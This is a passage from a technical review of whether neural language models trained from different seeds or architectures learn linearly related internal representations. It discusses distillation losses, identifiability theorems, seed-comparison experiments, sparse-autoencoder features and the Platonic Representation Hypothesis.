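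The experiments don't fully isolate the effect in the counterexample, though. On the artificial data and the bird images, the students that matched logits also reached a lower KL divergence from their teachers than the KL students did. So the KL students hadn't reached the minimum of their own loss, and slow or difficult training may explain some of their poorer results. A cleaner test would compare students with the same KL divergence but different logit distances. The teachers were also unusual because they were trained explicitly to make the attributes linearly readable.

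Nielsen and colleagues leave the comparison on language models to future work, and nobody seems to have done it yet. Distillation of language models usually uses KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) uses a method that turns the logits into probabilities and minimises the KL divergence between them, although it is called "logits distillation". *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) uses KL divergence in both directions. The reverse direction penalises the student for putting probability on tokens to which the teacher gives low probability, but it doesn't require the student to rank those tokens in the same order.

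Matching logits might also work less well with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens than with 33 kinds of bird. Most tokens are implausible in most contexts, and a teacher's logits for them may be mostly noise. A student that gives every logit equal weight could use much of its capacity to copy that noise. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff. KL divergence ignores the unlikely tokens, which is harmless if their logits are noise but a problem if they contain the structure we want to keep.

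### What about inner layers?

All of these guarantees concern the last layer, but interpretability researchers often study earlier layers, which can hold information that never reaches the output. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) trained small networks to read answers from a language model's inner states. These probes answered reasoning questions more accurately than the model itself, by up to 5.6% on the AQuA-RAT algebra problems. Part of the gap may come from the probes' training, since the model saw only five worked examples in its prompt. Still, a student can't learn from the outputs what they don't contain, whichever distance it minimises.

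Identifiability is also harder to prove for an inner layer, because later layers can undo almost any change to it. For example, one network could store a number at some layer while another stores its cube. If the second network's next layer takes the cube root, the outputs are identical, but no linear map relates the two representations.

Nelson and colleagues restrict how much the later layers can undo. Divide a network into the part that computes the inner representation and the part that turns it into the output. Suppose that every optimal training run produces the same outputs, and that the later part stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. This is a local bi-Lipschitz condition. The inner representations of any two optimal runs then match up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most

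ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ are constants that don't depend on the model.

When L = 0, the later part preserves small distances exactly, so if the outputs are equal, the two inner representations have the same geometry and can differ only by a rigid movement. As L grows, the outputs determine less of that geometry. When L is small, the error falls only with the square root of L. At L = 0.01, which allows distances to change by 1%, the square-root term is already 0.14, and reducing it tenfold would require an L about 100 times smaller.

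The error ε allows only for distortion by the later layers, not for imperfect training. Both models must still be at the optimum with unlimited data, so the theorem doesn't extend the guarantees for logit distance to inner layers, and it gives no finite-sample rate.

Nelson and colleagues describe the bi-Lipschitz condition as "difficult to test empirically". It has to hold around every inner vector that the data can produce, in every direction, so testing a sample of contexts can reveal a violation but can't rule one out. They point out that many common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. But a language model's later layers may discard details that don't help to predict the next token. If they do, they shrink distances in those directions to zero, and no finite L satisfies the condition.

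To test the theorem, Nelson and colleagues used autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The decoder had three layers. The linear part of each layer preserved lengths, and the nonlinear part multiplied negative numbers by a factor α between 0 and 1 and left positive numbers unchanged. The decoder can therefore shrink a distance by a factor of at most 1/α³, which is 1 when α = 1, 8 when α = 0.5 and 1,000 when α = 0.1. When α = 0, there is no limit.

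They trained pairs of autoencoders from different seeds, found the best rigid transformation between their compressed representations, and measured the average error that remained. As the theorem predicts, the error was smaller when the decoder distorted distances less. However, α also controls how nonlinear the network is. At α = 1 the whole autoencoder is linear, and the best linear compression is normally unique up to a rotation anyway. The test also measured the average error, while the theorem limits the largest error. The results support the predicted trend but don't show how large L is in a language model.

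### States that the next token doesn't constrain

Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, shows that a perfect next-token predictor can leave part of its internal state unconstrained. Hong divides the state into T, which contains everything needed to predict the next token, and s, which the unembedding ignores. At every step, s changes by a random amount that cannot be predicted from the past. The model achieves the lowest possible loss whatever s contains.

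The free part matters more for models that run several internal steps without writing a token, feeding their own state back in each time. The best guess for s is that it stays where it was. If each random step has variance ρ, the expected squared error of this guess after H steps is Hρ, so eight steps give eight times the error of one. Measuring next-token loss on ordinary text can't detect this error.

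Hong's result is a construction and doesn't show that trained models have such a part. The drift in the example also doesn't affect the text, because T never depends on s. In a model whose later steps use s, errors that the loss never penalised could change what the model writes.

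## Do models trained from different random seeds learn the same representations?

The linear identifiability theorem compares two models with the same output distribution, vocabulary and vector dimension. Training runs that differ only in their random seed come as close to this as real models can. They share an architecture, training corpus and loss, so they also have the same optimum, and only the initial parameters and the order of the data differ. If even these models had unrelated embeddings, the theorem would be unlikely to describe models that also differ in size or training data. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared seeds to get a rough upper limit on how much similarity to expect after larger changes.

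### How to compare two training runs

A sound comparison has four steps:

1. Run both models on text that neither saw in training, and record both embeddings of every context.
2. Set some of the documents aside. On the rest, use least squares to find the linear map that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's.
3. Apply this map to the documents set aside and measure the error, for instance as the share of the variance that the map fails to explain. A perfect map scores 0, and always guessing the average embedding scores 1.
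4. Repeat the procedure after shuffling the contexts of one model, so that each embedding has a partner from an unrelated context. This gives the null baseline, the score that unrelated representations would get by chance.

The second and third steps use different documents because a linear map can fit some of the variance by chance. A map between two models with 768-dimensional embeddings has about 590,000 parameters. If we fit it to n contexts, it explains about 768/n of the variance in those contexts even when the two models have nothing in common. That is 100% at 768 contexts and still 10% at 7,680.

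It also helps to compare the representations using less flexible maps, such as a permutation, which can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, or a rigid map, which can't stretch or shear the space. The theorem guarantees only a general linear map, so if a rigid map fits just as well, the representations are more similar than the models' predictions require.

### The first experiments

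Roeder and colleagues compared two small word models trained on the Billion Word Dataset. Plots of their embeddings of held-out text looked different, but a linear map made the points nearly coincide. They also trained classifiers on an artificial problem that met all the theorem's conditions, with points in a plane divided into 18 classes by their angle. The mean canonical correlation between two such classifiers reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps.

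The experiments on data and capacity used photographs from CIFAR-10. Each network saw a patch from the top half of a photograph and had to pick out the matching patch from the bottom half among several distractors. Across five pairs of networks, similarity rose during training. It was also higher with more training data and with wider hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units. Expecting the same data and capacity trends in language models is an extrapolation from these results on image patches.

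For language models, Roeder and colleagues compared the four released sizes of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and took the vectors from the last layer and three earlier layers. They kept the 16, 64, 256 or 768 directions of greatest variation, computed the mean canonical correlation for every pair of models, and averaged the results. The last layer scored highest, as the theorem would suggest. Roeder and colleagues describe its scores as approaching 1.

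However, this experiment compared four models of different widths, not models that differed only in their seeds. Under the diversity condition, models of different widths cannot have equal distributions. Even the most complete comparison left out more than half of the largest model's 1,600 dimensions. Roeder and colleagues also computed the score on the same vectors they used to fit the canonical correlations, which makes any score somewhat too high. The result is good evidence that the strong directions in GPT-2 models are nearly linearly related, but it provides little evidence about the weak ones.

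### Two Pythia models

Nelson and colleagues directly compared two independently trained Pythia models, each with 160 million parameters. They fitted several kinds of map between the models' final hidden states and measured the average distance between each mapped vector and its target. They divided this average by the largest distance between any two vectors, so an error of 0.1 means that the map misses by a tenth of that largest distance on average.

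The table also includes two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, and a pair of ResNet-18 image classifiers. The models in one of the autoencoder pairs differ in size.

| Pair | Permutation | Rigid map | Linear map | Independent component analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair A | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
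| Masked autoencoders, pair B | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

Nelson and colleagues overstate the result when they write that GPT-class models "exhibit excellent linear alignment". The linear map's error is about three times as large for the Pythia pair as for the autoencoders, and only the ResNet pair's error is larger. Replacing the permutation with a linear map removes 40% of the Pythia pair's error, compared with 54% for the ResNet pair and about 80% for the autoencoders.

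The pattern across the columns is also odd. For next-token predictors, the theory guarantees a linear map between the representations, but the map need not be rigid. Allowing stretches and shears lowers the Pythia error by only 13%. For autoencoders, the theorem about inner layers guarantees a nearly rigid map, but allowing stretches and shears cuts the errors by more than half. Either the two Pythia models' representations happen to match mostly up to a rotation, or much of the remaining difference isn't linear.

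Whether an error of 0.131 is large depends on how the embeddings are spread out. Suppose a typical embedding lies at distance 1 from the average, and embeddings point in unrelated directions, so two of them are typically about 1.4 apart. If 1.4 is also the largest distance between any two, always guessing the average gives an error of 0.71, and a map with an error of 0.131 leaves only about 3% of the variance unexplained. But if a few outliers raise the largest distance to 6, guessing the average gives an error of 0.17, and the same map leaves more than 60% unexplained. Nelson and colleagues don't report the error from guessing the average, or a null baseline, which would distinguish these cases.

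They also fitted and scored each map on the same vectors, which came from the models' training data. Errors would probably be larger on new text, especially for the linear map, which has about twice as many free parameters as the rigid one. With only one pair of models, we can't tell how much the result varies between seeds.

The last column of the table shows results from a test of whether two models can be aligned without comparing them. Nelson and colleagues rescaled each model's vectors so that every direction had the same variance, then used independent component analysis to find axes along which the values were as independent as possible. If these axes reflect something that both models learned, the two sets of coordinates should match apart from their order and signs. This method achieved only a quarter of the best rigid map's improvement for the Pythia pair, and between 38% and 59%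 for the other pairs.

### What the PolyPythias probes measured

*PolyPythias* adds 45 training runs to the original Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes. To study whether linguistic information in the models is stable, Van der Wal and colleagues trained linear probes for seven tasks, including labelling parts of speech, finding names, identifying words that refer to the same thing, and judging sentiment. Each probe took a weighted mix of all the layers as input.

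The probes' accuracy changed in much the same way during training in every seed. It began to improve around step 1,000, rose quickly until about step 10,000 and then mostly levelled off, although it later fell on some tasks in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues also measured how compactly a probe could extract the information, and this measure stabilised at about the same time. They conclude that token representations remain similar across seeds.

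That conclusion is weaker than linear identifiability, because each model had its own probe and no map was fitted from one seed to another. If probes find parts of speech equally well in two models, that information is easy to read from both. But a probe with seven labels reads at most seven directions out of hundreds, so the rest of the models' representations could still be unrelated.

One of their measurements does compare directions, but only within a single run. They calculated the angle between the subspaces that the probes used at successive checkpoints, where 0° means the same subspace and 90° means perpendicular subspaces. The angle fell to about 20° by the end of training, so the directions that carried this information were changing less but had not stopped changing.

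Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for unusual runs, flagging any whose final accuracy on four tasks was more than two standard deviations from the average for seeds of the same model size. This flagged only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, and the loss had spiked in both. Statistics of the models' parameters identified the same two runs and showed early signs of the instability.

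Outliers like these can distort a comparison of seeds. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and 17 of them include at least one of the two outliers. An average over all 45 pairs would mix ordinary variation between seeds with the effects of failed training, so researchers should report the 17 pairs separately.

### Do the same neurons appear in every seed?

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether individual neurons, the single units in a model's hidden layers, have counterparts across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens and found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it most strongly. As a baseline, they repeated the search after replacing the other model's neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded this baseline by more than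 0.5.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the test for universality. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Most of the universal neurons had a clear meaning. Some responded to words beginning with a particular letter, and one responded when the previous token contained a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons appear early in training and become more common as it continues. It also reports that switching them off changes the models' predictions far more than switching off other neurons.

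Low percentages like these are compatible with linear identifiability, because a linear map can relate two models' representations exactly even when no individual coordinates match. Suppose one model stores two independent quantities with equal variance, a and b, in two coordinates, and another stores (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. A 45-degree rotation turns one representation into the other exactly, but no coordinate in one model correlates with any coordinate in the other by more than 0.71. After a random rotation in 768 dimensions, each coordinate's highest correlation with any original coordinate is typically only about 0.12.

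We can't rotate a layer of neurons and then undo the rotation in the next layer, as we can with embeddings, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. But the neurons in a layer affect the rest of the network only through the sum of their contributions. In GPT-2 medium, each layer has 4,096 neurons that add to a vector of 1,024 numbers, so quite different sets of neurons could produce nearly the same sums, and the theorem doesn't constrain which neurons produce the embeddings.

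### Do sparse features recur?

Many researchers study sparse features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, which ideally corresponds to one recognisable property of the text.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders from different seeds on the same language model. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of 32,768 features were shared for Pythia-160M, and 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Many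 of these features still had a clear meaning.

The share of features that match across seeds depends heavily on the dictionary and how it was trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training and an older type of autoencoder. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a dictionary of only 15 features and found that about 93% matched on average. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that 2.7% of features recurred in Gemma 3 and 2.3% in a Llama model, but it counted two features as a match only if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity was high.

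All three studies kept the language model fixed and changed only the autoencoder's seed. The autoencoders learned different features even though they were trained on identical vectors, which have the strongest linear agreement possible. With tens of thousands of features available, a vector of 768 numbers can be written as a sparse sum in many ways, and training finds different ones. If retraining the autoencoder on one model reproduces only 42% of its features, a 40% match between two models is no evidence that the models differ.

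### Carrying features from one seed to another

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine Pythia language models, each with 70 million parameters, trained from different seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model and applied it to the others, mostly at inner layers. At those layers, it explained on average between −211% and 75% of the variance, where a negative figure means it did worse than predicting the mean. Applying a single rotation to the other model's vectors raised the figure to between 85% and 99%.

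A baseline from the same work weakens this evidence that the models share features up to a rotation. In a much smaller model trained on sequences of brackets, the autoencoder explained 98% to 99% of the variance in rotated vectors from other seeds, but also 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same average and the same correlations between coordinates. Most of the explained variance could therefore come from lining up the directions of greatest variance, whether or not the two models respond to the same contexts.

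A better test is whether a feature is active in the same contexts in both models. In the Pythia models, the average correlation was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the layer. So rotation reveals real agreement, but it is partial for most features. Agreement was weakest just before the unembedding, where the linear identifiability theorem applies. But the theorem also allows stretches and shears, and McCann tested only rotations.

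Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. In most inner layers, at least 99% of the features in one model's autoencoder had a close counterpart in another's before any rotation, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. But McCann also found that the rotations between models looked completely random, and after a random rotation in 512 dimensions, a feature's best match among about 4,000 should have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16.

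One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random values and many features barely changed during training. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that all started from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed explains the close matches other researchers had found between layers.

### The measurement that is still missing

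The theory of near-identifiability links logit distance to embedding similarity, so the natural test is to measure both on the same pairs of language models. No published study appears to have done this at scale. Nielsen and colleagues measured both, but only on artificial data and images. Fehlauer and colleagues measured the KL divergence between Pythia models trained from different seeds but did not compare their embeddings. Nelson and colleagues compared the embeddings of one pair of models without measuring how much the two models' predictions differed.

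The closest evidence so far comes from Picozzi (2026), *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*. For each of ten models, Picozzi calculated how much the predictions differ between every two contexts in a set, and ranked the pairs of contexts by this difference. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88. When Picozzi ranked the pairs by the distance between last-layer vectors instead, it was 0.61.

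The lower figure doesn't count against linear identifiability, because these models differ in design as well as seed, and the linear maps that the theorem allows can change ordinary distances between vectors. Picozzi's measure of predictions also gives rare tokens little weight, unlike logit distance. For example, swapping two tokens' probabilities of 0.0019 and 0.0001 moves a prediction by only about 3% of the largest possible distance on Picozzi's measure.

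The missing study would need only modest computing resources for small models. The logits of a Pythia model for 10,000 contexts and 50,000 tokens take up about two gigabytes. From these logits, researchers could calculate the logit distance between two seeds, the variance of the logits along each direction, and the lower bound on the mean canonical correlation. They could then compare this bound with the correlation they measure. If the two are close, the small logit distance is enough to explain why the embeddings agree. If the bound is near zero and the embeddings still agree, something the theorem leaves out, such as how the models were trained, must explain the agreement.

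## Do models of different design learn the same representations?

The linear identifiability theorem doesn't depend on architecture, so it covers any two next-token predictors with the same vocabulary and equal output distributions. Models from different developers rarely come close to meeting these conditions. Most have different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. If one tokeniser keeps "walked" as a single token and another splits it into "walk" and "ed", the two models' logits refer to different outputs, and the proof can't equate them. Models trained on different text also have different targets, so their output distributions would differ even after perfect training. An image model and a language model have no outputs in common.

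The theorems therefore imply nothing about such pairs. If the models' representations agree anyway, the cause must be something the theorems leave out, such as similar data or training methods.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data, objectives and kinds of input differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, text and images correspond to the shadows, and larger models with more varied training should recover more of the world that produces them.

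The hypothesis can be stated precisely for an idealised case in which images and text both record every event without losing information. A contrastive learner, which learns to tell observations that occurred close together from random pairs, then learns vectors whose inner products measure how much more often two events occur together than chance would predict. The events are the same in both media, so image vectors and text vectors have the same inner products up to a constant, and the same distances. This is a closer match than the linear identifiability theorem guarantees, because that theorem allows representations to differ by an invertible linear map, which can change distances. But the argument is about contrastive learners, not next-token predictors, and real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows.

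Huh and colleagues supported the hypothesis with two comparisons. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks had representations more similar to one another than the weaker models did. They also gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images. But the similarity reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

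### Global and local similarity

Instead of fitting a map between two models' vectors, these studies mostly compare how each model relates the items to one another. The inner products between all pairs of n items form an n × n matrix called a kernel. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) first shifts each model's vectors so that their average is zero, and then compares the kernels K and K′:

CKA = Σ K_ij K′_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ K′_ij²), where each sum runs over all pairs of items i and j.

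The score is 1 when one kernel is a multiple of the other. It measures global similarity because every pair of items contributes to it.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap measures local similarity. For each item, we find the k closest items in each model, calculate the fraction that the two models share, and then average over all items. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and 1,024 image-caption pairs. The score depends on which items are closest, but not on how close they are.

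Two models with identical outputs can score poorly on both measures. The earlier linear map doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the CKA between the original and stretched vectors is 0.75, although their mean canonical correlation is 1. The map can also change which points are nearest neighbours. The point (1, 0) is closer to the origin than (0, 1.5), but the map moves them to (2, 0) and (0, 0.75), so the second point becomes closer.

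Conversely, two models' representations can share all their nearest neighbours even when no linear map relates them. If we bend a straight line of points into a half-circle, every point keeps its nearest neighbours, but no linear map undoes the bend.

### Why unrelated representations can score well

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations have nothing in common.

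Two models can have a high CKA partly because their representations have many dimensions. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so each item has a large inner product with itself and a small one with every other item. If this is true in both models, their kernels (the matrices of these inner products) look alike, and the CKA is high even if the representations are unrelated. If all d dimensions vary equally, unrelated representations of n items score about d/(n + d) on average. With 1,024 items, that is 0.43 for 768 dimensions and 0.80 for 4,096. Real embeddings vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers this baseline but doesn't remove it. The baseline for neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

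Greater depth also raises scores. Researchers don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, and two 32-layer models give 1,024. The best score tends to rise with the number of comparisons, even when all the scores are due to chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

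1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and take the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold c that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c.

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. Shuffling leaves both models' width, depth and internal geometry unchanged, so c includes whatever these contribute by chance.

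### What remains after the correction

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability. Unbiased CKA already corrects for width. Procrustes distance, which they calculated for only 48 pairs, measures the mismatch that remains after the best rotation.

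| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both local and global measures, so vision and language models share some global structure. The evidence that they share more global structure as language models improve became weaker. For linear CKA, however, the correlation was 0.45, so it is too strong to say that the trend disappeared.

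The score from a version of CKA that responds only to very close pairs of items fell to about zero after the correction. The models therefore agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

However, the correction may go too far. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the score s comes from the layers that match best, while the threshold c tends to follow the layers with the highest chance baseline, which may be different layers. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, for a corrected score of 0.33. A larger model has a best score of 0.50, but one very wide-ranging layer raises its threshold to 0.35, which lowers its corrected score to 0.23. In the first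 LLaMA models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end, the trend in CKA kept its direction after correction.

They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. But their argument doesn't readily explain the result for unbiased CKA. Its chance baseline is zero in every layer, so the correction should have made little difference, but the trend vanished for this measure too.

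### Relationships and distances

Neighbour overlap is local and doesn't depend on exact distances, while CKA is global and does. To separate these two differences, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) added a global measure that doesn't depend on exact distances. It counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, each of which connects all the items with links of the smallest possible total length. After the shuffling correction, this overlap generally rose with model size, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the same 204 pairs was 0.968.

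They then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more its length differed between the two models. At a tolerant setting, where a 10% mismatch lowers the weight by about 9%, the scores fell to 83% to 86% of their original values. At a stricter setting, where a 1% mismatch lowers the weight by 63%, they fell to only 5.5% to 5.8%. The size of the drop is not very informative, because a stricter rule can only lower the scores. But the scores also rose less with model size as the rule became stricter, which is more informative. Better models seem to group items more similarly, but the evidence that their distances are also more similar is much weaker.

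The spanning tree is less global than it looks, because Shi and colleagues proved that it always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. They found that these links made up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared, so most of the tree overlap repeats the nearest-neighbour result. The models shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but this overlap had no clear trend with model size.

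### How fine is the shared structure?

Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are the closest 1%, so comparing them is a fairly coarse test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of neighbours at ten but searched for them in larger collections. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

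In a small collection, both models might match a picture of a car with another car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model's closest match can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed roughly constant as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

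Missing details in the captions explain only part of this. Longer captions raised the similarity between vision and language models, but it stopped rising at 100 to 250 words, when it was still well below the similarity between two vision models.

It is also uncertain whether language models' representations keep getting closer to those of vision models as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the original trend when capability was measured with reasoning and knowledge tests, though the trend partly continued with tests closer to text prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend persists for newer models when the captions are informative enough. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that language models differ in how consistently they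 represent different captions of the same scene, and that correcting for this changes both the ranking of models and the apparent effect of size.

### Language models from different families

Language models all work with text, and their representations agree much more closely than those of models that work with different media. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models, from several families, written descriptions of photographs. Within each category of photograph, they ranked pairs of descriptions by the distance between their representations in each model. The rank correlations between models were 0.94 to 0.98.

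That result may overstate how well individual embeddings match. The procedure averages a model's vectors over all the tokens in a description, and an average over hundreds of tokens probably reflects the topic more than it reflects any one prediction. The linear identifiability theorem is about the embedding of a single context.

Picozzi's rank correlation of 0.88 for distances between models' predictions comes from single contexts. The ten models included transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models, with four tokenisers and between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. For distances between middle-layer vectors, the correlation was 0.62, about the same as at the last layer. Picozzi ranked pairs of contexts within each model, so there was no need to match one model's tokens with another's.

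To check whether tokenisation differences distorted the result, Picozzi also converted every prediction into probabilities for the first byte of the text that follows, which in English is usually one character. This gave all the models the same set of possible outputs, and the agreement between models with different tokenisers was 0.91. In the original comparison, at least 98% of the agreement remained after controlling for spelling or predictions based on short word sequences.

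Models can group contexts in similar ways even when their predicted distributions are far from equal. For pairs with the same tokeniser, Picozzi measured the distance between the square roots of the two models' probabilities, which can be at most 1.41. The median over contexts was between 0.30 and 0.71, depending on the pair. The KL divergence is never less than the square of this distance, so in half of the contexts it was at least 0.09 nats for the closest pair and 0.50 nats for the furthest. The rank correlations for these pairs were still between 0.76 and 0.83, because most of the disagreement had little effect on which contexts were close together.

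### Translation without paired examples

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) tests a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's vectors into another model's space using a million vectors from each. The two sets are computed from different texts, so vec2vec can't pair vectors by text and has to rely on the overall shapes of the sets.

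The translator is a neural network with several training goals. A second network, trained to tell translated vectors from real ones, should be unable to do so. Translating a vector into the other space and back should return the original, and translation should preserve the inner products between vectors. When Jha and colleagues removed the inner-product goal, the translator matched almost no texts correctly, although this may only show how difficult the training is.

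When trained with all its goals, the translation method worked well between models built on different base networks. In 82% to 100% of cases, the translated vector was closer to the correct one than to any of the other 8,191 candidates. A standard matching method succeeded in almost none, even though it had the candidates in advance.

The cosine similarities between translated and correct vectors ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 for these pairs, but they are harder to interpret. For one pair, the translator reached 0.87, but the standard method reached 0.85 while matching almost no texts correctly, presumably because most vectors in that space point in similar directions. The highest similarity overall was 0.92, between two models that both started from BERT, an older language model. Their vectors already matched perfectly without translation, so this pair provides little evidence about whether independent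 models agree.

The method also has practical limits:

- Accuracy between different base networks fell to between 1% and 60% on medical records, which were unlike the training texts.
- For translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions together, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%.
- In a test on one pair of models, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 vectors from the source model but only 1% with 10,000.
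- Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

These results may not apply to next-token predictors. Training an embedding model directly rewards it for placing similar texts close together, whereas next-token loss doesn't determine the distances between embeddings. The translator is also nonlinear, so its success doesn't show that a linear map would be enough. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same task, which is closer to what the identifiability theorem describes.

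### Shared neighbours and linear maps

Models of different design represent partly the same items as similar, and the overlap is greater between language models than between language models and vision models. Such overlap is a different property from linear identifiability, as the stretch and half-circle examples show.

Shi and colleagues studied linear autoencoders in the limit of very small training steps. They proved that two runs that reach the optimum on the same data have representations related by an invertible linear map. But if the runs start from independent random parameters, the CKA between their representations is almost surely below 1, even with unlimited data. A low CKA between two language models therefore doesn't show that linear identifiability has failed.

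Experiments that fit a linear map between models are closer to the theorem. Huh and colleagues cite several studies of model stitching, in which researchers feed the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another through a trained linear layer. In one study, a single linear projection connected a vision model to a language model well enough for the language model to describe images and answer questions about them. But the projection only had to carry the information needed for these tasks, so the rest of the two representations could still be unrelated.

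A better test would compare two language models that differ in architecture but share a vocabulary, a training corpus and a width. Pythia and Mamba are good candidates because both were trained on the Pile with the same tokeniser, and their versions with about 2.8 billion parameters have 2,560-dimensional embeddings. Researchers could measure the logit distance between the two models and the error of the best linear map between their representations on new text, then do the same for two Pythia models that differ only in their random seed. If the errors were similar, changing the architecture would affect the representations no more than changing the seed.

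## Why do trained models agree when the theorems do not require it?

Two models can have completely different embeddings even when the KL divergence between them is small. Yet models trained from different seeds share much of their strongest structure, and models with different designs agree on which texts are similar. Identifiability explains this agreement only to the extent that the models' outputs match. Something else about the models, the training or the text may explain the rest. One of the field's open problems, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), is to determine in what sense differently trained models learn similar representations.

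Researchers have proposed four explanations: large networks can all reach the same good solution, gradient descent is more likely to reach some solutions than others, the statistics of language impose a shape on the vectors, and models learn the same things in the same order during training. These can all be true at once, but they make different predictions.

### Capacity

Identifiability theorems treat the embedding as an arbitrary function, so they do not depend on the size of the hidden layers. If capacity causes agreement, widening those layers should make models more alike.

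In the width experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, wider networks were closer in distribution and had more similar representations, which fits this prediction. The distances between wider networks also varied less across pairs of seeds. The experiment used points drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian, and each class consisted of two opposite slices of the plane. The networks had three fully connected layers, and their embeddings were two-dimensional at every width.

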